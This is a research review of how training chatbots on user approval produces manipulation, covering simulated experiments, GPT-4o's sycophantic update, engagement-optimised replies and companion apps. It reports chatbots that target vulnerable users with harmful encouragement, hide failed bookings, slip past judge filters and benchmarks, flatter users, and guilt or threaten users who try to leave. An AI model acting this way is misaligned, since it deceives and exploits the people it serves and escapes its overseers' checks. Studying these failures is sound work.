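Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, wrote about 128,000 opening situations, so the chatbot never met the same one twice. In most settings a second copy of Llama played the user. Where its ratings were too unrealistic, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, took over. Each round of training had five steps:

1. The current version of the chatbot talks to a batch of users.
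2. The model playing the user rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. The rest drop out.
4. The training method makes replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second group less likely.
5. The adjusted chatbot starts the next round.

Step 4 used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO. KTO trains on replies that are each marked good or bad, so it suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down data better than the usual method, which needs two replies to the same prompt. Nobody showed the chatbot a manipulative reply, so a new tactic could arise only through random variation in what it wrote. A company would be running much the same loop if it released a chatbot, collected its users' ratings and retrained the chatbot on them.

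Williams and colleagues chose four uses in which they expected trouble.

| Setting | What earned approval | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user has a problem such as drinking, gambling or theft, and wants permission to carry on | To encourage the user and leave out the consequences |
| Booking | The booking tool always fails, the user can't see this, and the user dislikes hearing about errors | To claim success, to cast doubt on the trip, or to carry on as if nothing had failed |
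| Advice on an action | The user is unsure about trying something harmful, and anyone who tries it has a good experience and rates later replies higher | To omit the risks, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | The user's question reveals an opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Before this training, the chatbot behaved well in almost every setting, although it already tended to agree with users' politics and sometimes gave bad advice to undecided users. Afterwards, in one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit considers selling medicines from her pharmacy to pay for tickets, and says she just needs someone to tell her the risk is all right. The chatbot calls the plan clever, describes the theft as borrowing against future winnings and tells her how to avoid being noticed.

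Williams and colleagues call this feedback gaming rather than "tampering", because "tampering" suggests a deeper, more lasting change in the user. The pharmacist already wanted permission when the conversation began, and the chatbot learned to give it. The therapy setting is therefore evidence that training can exploit a weakness, but it has little bearing on whether training can produce a preference shift. The setting with undecided users is closer to the influence incentive in Bob's case, since the chatbot received more reward by changing what the user did afterwards.

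In exploratory runs, the researchers also lengthened the horizon to up to ten steps, which in theory makes more kinds of influence worthwhile. Harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with horizons of one or two steps. Training was unstable at that length, so this is only weak evidence about the results a better method would produce.

### Targeting two users in a hundred

Most people who tell a chatbot about a gambling problem presumably don't rate it highly for telling them to gamble. One might expect their low ratings to protect the few who do.

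Suppose a chatbot has 100 users and earns 1 point for a thumbs up, −1 for a thumbs down and 0 for no rating. Of these users, 98 want honest advice, so they give sound advice a thumbs up and harmful encouragement a thumbs down. The other two are gameable, meaning that harmful replies can win their approval. They give harmful encouragement a thumbs up and leave sound advice unrated.

| What the chatbot does | Points from 98 ordinary users | Points from 2 gameable users | Average |
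|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 98 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Encourages everyone | −98 | 2 | −0.96 |
| Encourages only the gameable users | 98 | 2 | 1.00 |

A chatbot that encourages everyone scores very badly, so ordinary users protect the others as long as the chatbot can't tell the two groups apart. Once it can, it scores highest by treating them differently.

Targeting raises the average by only 0.02, and the chatbot loses 2 points for each ordinary user it encourages by mistake. If it misjudged much more than 1 per cent of ordinary users, it would score higher by giving everyone sound advice. Encouraging a user raises the expected score only if the chance that the user is gameable exceeds two in three. Targeting therefore requires good information about users, which a personalised chatbot also needs to be helpful.

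Williams and colleagues tested this in the therapy setting. The chatbot received notes about each user, as if from earlier conversations. The notes described gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and other users as independent. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while advising the rest properly.

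The researchers also trained a version of the chatbot on a group of users of whom 10 per cent were gameable, then presented it with the same man twice, with different notes about him. He has been off methamphetamine for three days, can barely stay awake at work, and asks about the small amount left in his car. When the notes described him as dependent on the chatbot's guidance, it urged him to take the drug and feel proud of himself. When they described him as willing to examine what his addiction had done to his family, it praised him for three days off the drug and suggested exercise or meditation.

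Because a note calling a user gullible is a very strong hint, the researchers also tried other cues, with half of the users gameable. In one test the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target the red group, and did so faster than with the original notes, perhaps because the word "gullible" had at first made it more careful. In another test nothing in the opening message distinguished the groups, so the chatbot had to tell them apart during the conversation. It gave harmful replies in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and, lacking clear cues, also in 20 per cent of those with everyone else. If only a few users were gameable, mistaking others for them would reduce the chatbot's approval more, and it would probably take fewer risks.

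### What the countermeasures did

Companies already train chatbots on collections of safe and unsafe replies. Williams and colleagues mixed such data into every round of training, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the added data made up three-quarters of the total.

They then had GPT-4o-mini judge the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried a general instruction, a longer set of principles and a five-point scale of harm. In a fourth version, they used the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy and political settings, the judge removed most of the bad conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

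In the booking task, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk people out of booking instead. This can be as mild as asking whether they really want to visit New York in this weather. The judge was given the record of the failed booking and instructions that hiding an error counts as deception, but it often missed this tactic. I find this the most worrying of the results because a traveller who decides to stay at home may never learn that anything went wrong, whereas one with a fictitious ticket will find out at the airport.

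Public benchmarks barely detected the change. One tests whether adding the user's opinion to quiz questions changes the model's accuracy. In another, the model comments on a poem, an argument or a piece of mathematics that the user claims to like or dislike. A third measures how often the model completes a sentence with toxic language. Even when all the users in training had been gameable, the chatbot often scored about the same as before. When 2 per cent were gameable, its scores were no different from before. Adding safety data improved the scores without fixing the behaviour in the therapy setting, so a company could easily think it had solved the problem.

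The benchmarks missed the harmful behaviour partly because the chatbots targeted vulnerable users, and a quiz question contains no sign that a vulnerable person is asking it. But the behaviour also spread beyond the situations used in training. The chatbot that had learned to nudge undecided users also lied about bookings, a task it had never practised. The benchmarks were therefore apparently testing for the wrong behaviours too.

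The researchers also had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. In one extreme test, the notes stated that thousands of doctors were certain the drug would kill the user, and only one reply in 20 advised against taking it. Occasionally the reasoning described exploiting the user's vulnerability as a goal. This may not be evidence of intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at an answer, and the researchers had used a very forceful prompt to get detailed reasons. They conclude only that training had skewed the reasoning towards whatever had earned approval.

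### How far simulated users can be trusted

Williams and colleagues concede that real booking tools don't fail every time and that people who try something dangerous don't reliably enjoy it. They say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge in plausible conditions, not to estimate how often it does. The figure of 2 per cent is likewise a setting in the experiment, not a survey finding about how many people would reward a chatbot for bad advice.

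The argument assumes only that a small group of such people exists and that there is some way to recognise them. That seems to me a fairly safe assumption for a product with many millions of users. It is less clear that their few thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings would be enough to shape a large model when a company combines user feedback with many other signals and the gain from targeting is a fiftieth of a point. In the simulated loop, by contrast, user approval was the main or only reward.

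The same behaviour emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models, up to the version with 27 billion parameters, so it was not specific to Llama. All of these are small models from 2024. A newer model would start with more thorough safety training but would also be better at working out what kind of person it is talking to, and I don't think we can tell from these experiments which would matter more. Williams and colleagues also cite a study with real evaluators by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback made models better at convincing people that wrong answers were right, though the stakes were much lower than in the therapy setting.

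### Chai's reward for the next message

By 2023, Chai Research was already using users' reactions to choose its chatbots' replies. On the company's app, people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company made those conversations longer.

They began with a version of GPT-J, an early language model with 6 billion parameters, that had been further trained on novels. They then built a reward model to predict from the recent conversation whether a given reply would keep the user talking. They trained it on records of what users had done, so the company did not need to pay anyone to judge replies. For each user message, the chatbot drafted four replies and the app displayed the one the reward model scored highest.

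Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she ought to go to bed. One draft reply wishes her goodnight, and another asks what her sister said in the end. If people usually leave after a goodnight but stay to answer a question, the reward model will score the question higher, and the woman will stay up a little later even though no one programmed the software to keep her awake.

The company compared three reward models over 30 days, testing each on a separate group of new users. The figures are changes relative to a group given the same chatbot without a reward model.

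| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10 per cent of users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30.3 per cent gain would raise that to about 13 per cent. Avoiding replies that users rejected lengthened conversations very little, but it improved retention twice as much as rewarding continued conversation did. Some of the gain therefore probably came from better replies, which counts in the company's favour.

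In other tests, reward models trained on more data lengthened conversations by up to 70 per cent. Users' explicit ratings were much less useful. Chai asked users to rate one reply in twenty, and 84 per cent of the ratings were the maximum of four stars. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by 1.2 per cent, which is within the margin of error. Models that predicted ratings of at least two stars or at least three lengthened them by about 9 and 10 per cent respectively, so avoiding bad replies helped more than seeking perfect ones.

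Irvine and colleagues did not measure whether anyone was better off or whether the favoured replies were manipulative. They assumed that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk for longer and come back. Their paper is also unfinished, with an "X" in place of some results. But the retention test used at least 10,000 new users per group, and its finding is hard to dismiss. Noticeably more people came back a month later when a small model picked the chatbot's replies, even though it only chose between ready-made ones. The company planned to go further and alternately retrain the chatbot and the reward model on the latest conversations, which would run the simulated loop with real people.

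### How GPT-4o's flattery passed its tests

OpenAI drew on users' approval twice in developing its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, first as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training and then in tests before release. In its second explanation of the update, OpenAI described the tests as small A/B tests, in which some users get a new version and the company compares their ratings, preferences between replies and usage with those of other users.

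*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), added details about those tests. In a passage quoted in varunprajan's blog post *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience*, it reported that a version known internally as HH stood out. Four employees said that users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH and said it felt off.

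The accounts differ on how clear that warning was. The technology site The Decoder, summarising the same investigation, reports that the team found HH too sycophantic but management released it anyway for the sake of engagement. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some testers had been more concerned about a change in tone and style. In both accounts, the objections to the new version were based on people's impressions, while the case for releasing it was based on numbers.

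The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests of behaviour, but none of the company's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, although it had research under way on related problems. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

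The forum post *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them* argues that releasing an update only when it improves retention amounts to a step of reinforcement learning. This process resembles the selection step in Krueger and colleagues' simulations but is slower, since OpenAI had made only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. A thumbs up rates a single reply, but a test that measures whether users return each day rewards effects that take days to appear. A company could therefore train its chatbot on immediate feedback but choose which version to release based on longer-term effects.

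OpenAI thought that the update's changes to memory and its fresher data may have contributed to the sycophancy, along with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to The Decoder, the version OpenAI restored also had problems with sycophancy. The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, but a collection of cases can't show how many of these crises flattery caused. Some of the alarming messages to OpenAI also dated from March, before this update.

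The episode also differs from the therapy experiment in how widespread the flattery was. Many people noticed it within two days and complained. If the update had flattered only the 2% of users most receptive to it, far fewer people would have complained, and the average figures in the A/B test might have looked just as good.

OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems as reasons to block a release and to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The second promise could reduce flattery that users come to regret, but it could also reward whatever keeps them coming back, depending on how the company measures satisfaction.

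### What flattering advice does to people

The most direct evidence about real users comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). The researchers studied social sycophancy, which they define as approval of the user's actions and self-image, as opposed to agreement with a factual claim. A chatbot can disagree with what a user says and still flatter her, for instance by answering "I think I did something wrong" with "You did what was right for you."

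The researchers first compared 11 models with human advisers. On general requests for advice, people endorsed what the asker had done or planned in 39 per cent of cases, while the models averaged about 87 per cent, 48 percentage points more. The abstract's figure of "49% more often than humans" seems to be a similar gap in percentage points, because a rate 49 per cent higher than 39 per cent would be only 58 per cent. A high rate isn't necessarily bad, because many plans deserve support. So the researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of these cases. They also endorsed 47 per cent of a set of actions involving deception, lawbreaking and other harms.

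One poster had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. According to The Decoder, the top human answer was that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the poster's intention to clean up and called it unfortunate that the park had not provided bins.

Three experiments with 2,405 American participants then tested how such replies affect people. In the first two, participants imagined being in the wrong in one of four disputes and read a reply that either backed them or took the community's view. They did not know how the community had voted. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it live with a chatbot for eight turns. Some talked to a sycophantic chatbot, about as approving as leading commercial ones, and the rest talked to one that disapproved of what they had done. The table gives the difference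 sycophancy made on scales from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 (62%) | +1.53 (43%) | +1.04 (25%) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 (−28%) | −1.03 (−21%) | −0.49 (−10%) |

Participants also wrote messages to the other person. Of those who had read disapproving replies, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read flattering ones. This may be partly because the flattering replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

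Yet participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality, trusted the source more, and were about 13 per cent more willing to return to it with similar questions. Some described the flattering chatbots as objective or honest. Neither a warm style nor a label attributing the reply to an AI or a person significantly changed how participants judged the conflict, although they trusted the source more when it was labelled as a person. The label didn't disclose that the advice leaned towards pleasing them.

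These effects are large for a single conversation, but part of each difference may come from criticism making people more contrite, because Cheng and colleagues compared flattering replies only with disapproving ones. They had no neutral condition because readers tended to take replies meant as neutral for approval. In the third experiment, nobody had established who was at fault. Some participants may have been in the right, and for them, becoming more convinced of it and less eager to apologise need not be a loss. The researchers asked about intentions straight after the conversation and did not check whether anyone later made peace.

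For a company that trains chatbots on user ratings, the preference for flattery matters more than the exact size of the harm. The result of the therapy experiment depended on a minority of unusual users who would reward dangerous advice. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, ordinary people gave higher ratings to replies that made them less willing to apologise, and none of the personal traits the researchers measured significantly changed this preference. Most people therefore seem susceptible to this milder form of manipulation, which doesn't require a chatbot to single anyone out.

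### Whether newer models flatter less

Newer models have since replaced those that Cheng and colleagues tested, which included GPT-4o and Llama-3, but later evidence does not suggest that the problem is going away by itself. Gubailovsky's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a report for the Russian magazine TechInsider, describes a Stanford study of how the known weaknesses of language models have changed. Almost half of them disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, and the newest models hardly ever invent references. Three weaknesses became worse, including the tendency to agree with the user. A plausible reason is that users complain when they find an invented reference, while many of them enjoy agreement.

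OpenAI's customers have pushed the company towards warmer chatbots. OpenAI planned to retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, after users had made it reverse an earlier attempt. Fortune (2026) reported that users were protesting again, partly because they found the newer GPT-5.2 cold. Only 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT users still chose GPT-4o every day, which Fortune estimated could be about 100,000 people. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had already given GPT-5 a warmer tone because people missed the old model's friendliness.

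Comparing models by a single rate of sycophancy can be misleading. Many tests measure how often a model changes its answer when challenged, which it may do because it lacks the relevant knowledge or because it defers to the user despite having it. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) separated these cases in multiple-choice tests and found that models with similar overall rates failed for different reasons. Gaps in knowledge accounted for most of a Llama model's failures, true sycophancy accounted for most of a Qwen model's, and a GPT model's failures were split between the two. More capable models should fail less often from gaps in knowledge, but greater knowledge does not by itself stop a model from deferring.

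Giving chatbots memory may make these problems worse. In 2025, OpenAI noticed that stored information about users sometimes made GPT-4o more sycophantic, though it had no evidence of a general effect. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested chatbots with persistent memory on moral and scientific questions and found that memory can amplify sycophancy. Memory can also hold the kind of information that allowed Williams and colleagues' chatbot to identify which users would thank it for bad advice.

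## Companion apps, attachment and dependence

Some people grow fond of a chatbot that agrees with them and is always available. Companies sell companion apps mainly on that fondness, offering a friend, a partner or a character to talk to. Replika gives each user a single companion, while Character.AI users can choose among many characters that other users have written. According to Harvard's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), about half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with their companion. A company that earns money from such relationships has a reason to make them hard to leave, and researchers have found apps that try to keep users from leaving when they say goodbye. It is much less clear whether companions make people lonelier or more dependent.

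### How attachment earns money

Companion apps make money from subscriptions, advertising and in-app purchases. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined six of the most popular apps. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai showed advertisements, and every app except Flourish, a wellness-focused app, sold premium extras.

Some people pay companion apps for intimacy. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun romances with chatbots between the ages of 18 and 25. One man preferred the app Kindroid because it would make explicit images and Replika would not. Another thought his companion was worth $40 because it claimed to have grown up autistic in an unsympathetic family, as he had. One woman's app gave her a fixed number of free messages a day. Her AI boyfriend would block her when they quarrelled,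 and she used up the free messages winning him back, so she had to pay for more.

Advertising and message limits bring in more money when people send more messages. A flat subscription brings in more when people stay longer, and because each reply costs the company money to generate, the most profitable subscriber stays for years and sends few messages. Suppose a subscription costs £10 a month and a fifth of subscribers cancel each month. The average subscriber then pays £50 over five months. If attachment halves the cancellation rate, the average rises to £100. Keeping subscribers matters a great deal to companion apps, which have long sessions but, according to De Freitas and colleagues, lose many of their users over time.

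Attachment also makes it harder for users to move to a competitor. In *The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026), users describe the time and effort it took to train a new companion after the old one had changed. But a company can also lose customers because of attachment. Some users left when an update altered their companion's personality, and one gave up on AI relationships altogether.

### Memory, confidences, neediness and notifications

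Several of Chen and Hiniker's participants said that their companion's memory made them feel close to it. One woman felt cared for when her companion brought up a small detail she had mentioned days earlier. A randomised trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, suggests that memory matters less than such accounts imply. In the trial, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks, and some were randomly assigned a version that could draw on their earlier conversations. Participants rated the chatbot's memory at 84 out of 100 with this feature and 33 without it, yet the feature had no detectable effect on most outcomes, including how engaging they found the chatbot. When the chatbot had no memory of them, participants still thought that a warm one knew them better than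 a cold one.

A companion that forgets may still put people off. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a second paper on the same 16 people, quotes a man who had argued with his mother and decided not to tell his companion about it, because he would have had to explain everything from the beginning.

Companions also encourage people to confide in them. Chen and Hiniker found that companions ended nearly every turn with a question, even when the conversation had reached a natural end. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to discuss emotional and personal matters and others to discuss British politics. Those who talked about personal matters scored 8.6 points higher out of 100 on reliance, which covered wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions, acting on its advice and using its information. The gap widened from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the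 fourth. Part of the gap may reflect the topic, since a debate about policy gives people little advice to act on.

Other companions talk as if they have needs of their own. Every morning, one woman told her companion that she loved it, and it would keep asking whether she really did. When a student complained that he was tired of studying, his companion's reply raised the question of whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he immediately asked what was worrying it. He was using ChatGPT, which OpenAI does not sell as a companion. Six of the 16 participants had their romance with a general-purpose chatbot, so a chatbot can become a needy companion even if the company that built it didn't intend that.

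HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* describes De Freitas's argument that people relate to companions through both attachment, turning to them for comfort, and caregiving, feeling responsible for looking after them. A sense of responsibility can bring users back to an app even when they do not expect to enjoy it, which benefits a company that wants regular use.

Notifications continue the relationship when the app is closed. While one participant was visiting her human boyfriend in another city, her companion sent messages asking why she was with someone else and telling her that he could be better, which she disliked. Chen and Hiniker did not measure whether such messages bring people back to the app, and messages this possessive could just as well lead people to turn notifications off.

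### What companions reply to a goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot instead of just closing the window. De Freitas and colleagues examined three sets of conversations and found that between 11 and 23 per cent contained a farewell, a share that could exceed half in long conversations. The software can detect from a farewell that the user is about to leave, while there is still time to reply.

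To find out how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye, De Freitas and colleagues had GPT-4o play the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." They repeated this 200 times for each app, and two people judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative. The reply was manipulative in 59 per cent of cases on PolyBuzz, 57 on Talkie, 31 on Replika, 26.5 on Character.AI and 13.5 on Chai, an average of 37.4 per cent across these five apps. A sixth app, Flourish, produced no such replies.

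The researchers then tested five of the tactics. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults talked to a companion for 15 minutes, sent a farewell and received either a neutral goodbye or a manipulative reply. They could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In another, 1,137 people read a single exchange from an imaginary app and said how likely they would be to stop using it.

| Reply to the farewell | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time spent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
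|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Says there is one more thing to tell the user | 16% | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 13% | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Complains that the user hasn't answered | 20% | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Protests that the user is leaving so soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Claims to exist only for the user and begs them to stay | 21% | 42 seconds | 70 |

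The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because some replies used several tactics. A sixth tactic, carrying on as if the user had not said goodbye, made up 3 per cent and was not part of the experiments.

All five replies kept people longer than the neutral one did. According to the abstract, engagement increased by up to 14 times, but from a baseline close to zero. People sent an average of 0.23 further messages after a neutral goodbye and 3.6 after the promise of one more thing, and the extra time came to 82 seconds. That could add up over hundreds of conversations, but nobody has yet shown that the trick keeps working on someone who has seen it many times.

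Curiosity explained much of the effect of promising one more thing, while the pushier replies made people angry enough to write back. People did not stay because they were enjoying the conversation. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant had sent at least one more message. In three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving, and 43 per cent of participants answered politely, some to spare the chatbot's feelings.

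The most effective reply, the promise of one more thing, did not make people measurably more inclined to give up the app, whereas begging and grabbing made them much more inclined to do so. A company that tested replies by session length and cancellations would therefore probably choose the reply that users object to least. Noticing the trick seems to offer some protection. De Freitas (2026), summarising the research for a later talk, reported that curiosity was less effective at keeping people when they perceived an intent to manipulate them. The promise therefore fits the definition of manipulation as hidden influence better than the grabbing does, because the purpose of the grabbing is obvious.

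None of this requires the user to be attached to the companion. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the promise of one more thing worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. Guilt had no detectable effect in the main experiment, but the participants had only just met the companion, so the experiments don't show whether begging works better on someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year.

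The audit also can't show that companies trained their apps to do this. Flourish differs from the others in its purpose as well as its incentives, and a character on PolyBuzz or Character.AI may be possessive because its author wrote it that way for users who enjoy melodrama. Chai, the company that selected replies by predicting whether they would keep the user talking, had the lowest rate of the five commercial apps. The researchers tested Chai through a programming interface, which may not behave exactly like the app. It may also be that rewarding longer conversations mostly favours interesting replies and has little effect on the final reply.

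### Leaving for good

Some people find it harder to end a relationship with a companion than to end a conversation. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants had a companion on Character.AI who insulted her and told her what not to wear. When she tried to break up with him, he said he would kill himself if she left. She knew he was not a real person, but the threat left her afraid to try another AI relationship. The character was based on a mentally ill man in a novel she had not read.

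A user can usually escape a chatbot's threats by closing the window. That doesn't work when the threat is to harm a character the user cares about, because closing the window then feels like causing the harm.

Other participants found it hard to leave even without any threat. A woman who had decided to delete Replika after her exams said the farewell conversation made her doubt the decision. When she logged in again years later for the study, her companion told her it had missed her. A man who wanted to give up Kindroid went back because his companions waved and moved their mouths when they talked.

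Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design companions to hold on to their users. Their study is good evidence that companions behave this way, but 16 volunteers, some of whom had already posted publicly about their relationships, can't show how often it happens. They also weren't a sample of people trying to leave. Ten were still in their relationships, some happily, and several of those who had left did so without much trouble. According to *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, one man no longer needed his companion once his exams were over, and one woman deleted hers about two months after turning to it to get over a breakup.

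Companies could make leaving easier. Chen and Hiniker suggest that companion apps should accept the end of a relationship gracefully. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (2026), which studied discussions in five online communities of companion users, found that no major platform had deliberately designed for endings.

### What a month with a warm chatbot does

Kirk and colleagues' trial comes closer than interviews to showing whether companions change people, because it randomly varied how warm the chatbot was. Interviews cannot show how the same people would have fared without a companion. The researchers used a steering vector, which is a fixed pattern of numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in one direction. Adding more of it made the chatbot friendlier and more likely to joke, describe feelings and show an interest in the person. Subtracting it made the chatbot cold and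 formal. Each participant talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes a day. The outcomes in the table are on scales from 0 to 100, except for the two health scores, which are in standard deviations (SD).

| Outcome | Difference between warm and cold versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 points |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
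| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health (depression, anxiety, general wellbeing) | 0.00 SD (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health (loneliness, contact with others) | +0.04 SD (95% interval −0.02 to 0.10) |

The warm versions made people like the chatbot more and want more of it, but their health stayed about the same. The intervals are narrow enough to rule out all but small average effects in either direction. This counts equally against the claims that a warm manner is good for people and that it harms the average user within a month.

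The rise in people's intention to seek AI companionship is some of the best evidence in this field for a preference shift, because the researchers assigned the chatbot versions at random and accounted for what people had wanted beforehand. In a parallel trial with 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the chatbot's warmth made no detectable difference to this intention a month later, so repeated use seems to matter. The effect is modest, though, and people who intend to seek AI companionship may not go on to download an app.

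By contrast, people's enjoyment of the warm versions fell slightly over time, while their enjoyment of the cold ones rose. In the first session people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. A company that trains its chatbot on ratings of single conversations would therefore overestimate how much people will like a warm manner in the long run. Very warm versions did worse than moderately warm ones on most measures. The typical model released in 2025 was slightly less warm than the version that people grew most attached to.

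Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which they regard as an early sign of dependence. Across all versions, 23 per cent of participants fitted this description, but that figure is hard to interpret because the researchers sorted everyone into four groups according to whether liking and wanting rose or fell, and ordinary fluctuation would put some people in each group. The comparison between versions is more informative. One more person showed the pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, and one more for every 11 when a warm manner was combined with emotional conversations. The researchers measured wanting by how sad people were when a conversation ended. This sadness rose mainly in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose the chatbot, so it may not indicate dependence.

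Talking about feelings did not help either. After a month, people who had discussed emotional matters had slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The first group was doing about as well as people in the parallel trial who had talked to the chatbot only once, while the politics group had improved a little. The researchers take this as a sign that emotional conversations are a missed opportunity rather than directly harmful. The comparison between trials is weaker than the others because the researchers did not assign people to the two trials at random.

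Researchers from MIT and OpenAI published another four-week randomised trial in 2025. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on such chatbots, describes the trial's results as mixed. Heavy or emotionally expressive use was associated with more loneliness and emotional reliance in some cases, while other kinds of use seemed to bring short-term relief. The researchers randomly assigned types of chatbot and conversation, but participants chose how long to talk, so the finding about heavy use may reflect lonely people talking for longer.

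Chen and Hiniker also cite a randomised experiment by Jiang and colleagues (2026), in which investing in a relationship with an AI companion took time and energy away from relationships with other people, but only in some groups.

### Experiments in which loneliness fell

The case for companions rests partly on experiments by De Freitas, who also led the research on farewells. The Stanford Social Innovation Review describes five experiments in which people who started out lonelier felt less lonely after talking to a companion that the researchers had made friendly and caring. In one data set from this research, 314 people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. De Freitas and colleagues think companions reduce loneliness because people feel heard.

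These results are compatible with those of Kirk and colleagues, because a conversation can relieve loneliness for an evening without changing how many friends a person has. Their trial also found that warm versions improved people's mood straight after a conversation, by 2.5 points out of 100, and that this benefit shrank over the month. The participants were a cross-section of British adults, most of whom were not very lonely, so a trial among lonely people might find a larger benefit.

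The purpose of the software may also matter. Petrova (2026), in *Therapists test an AI dating simulator*, reports that men who had long been single felt less lonely after three months with a guided dating simulation. Therapists used it to help the men practise for real relationships, whereas a subscription app would lose a customer each time such practice succeeded.

### Surveys, and why lonely people complicate them

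The largest survey of companion users found that people who use chatbots mainly for companionship have lower wellbeing. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, 237 of whom also donated their chat histories. About 12 per cent gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots. After adjusting for age, gender, relationship status and how intensively people used the app, this group scored 0.48 lower on a wellbeing measure than the other users (95 per cent confidence interval 0.25 to 0.70). That is about the same as the difference between single people and people with partners in the same analysis.

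The association ran in the same direction when the researchers instead identified companionship from users' descriptions of their chatbots or from the donated chats. It was stronger among people who used chatbots intensively or confided in them more, but only when the researchers identified companionship from people's stated main reason for using them. Intensive use in general was associated with higher wellbeing, which doesn't fit the idea that more chatbot use simply makes people unhappy.

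Announcing the paper, Stanford (2026) reported that opening up to chatbots had made some people feel worse, and quoted Diyi Yang, one of the researchers, as saying that many people "actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". The survey can't establish that chatbots caused these feelings, because participants were questioned only once and, as noted in the paper, unhappy people may be more likely to seek out companions.

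A made-up example shows how much difference this could make. Suppose that 200 people in a town of 1,000 are lonely, that companion apps have no effect on anyone, and that 30 per cent of lonely people use one compared with 10 per cent of the rest. The town will have 60 lonely users and 80 others, so 43 per cent of users will be lonely, compared with 16 per cent of the 860 people who don't use companion apps. A survey would find this large difference even though the apps had no effect.

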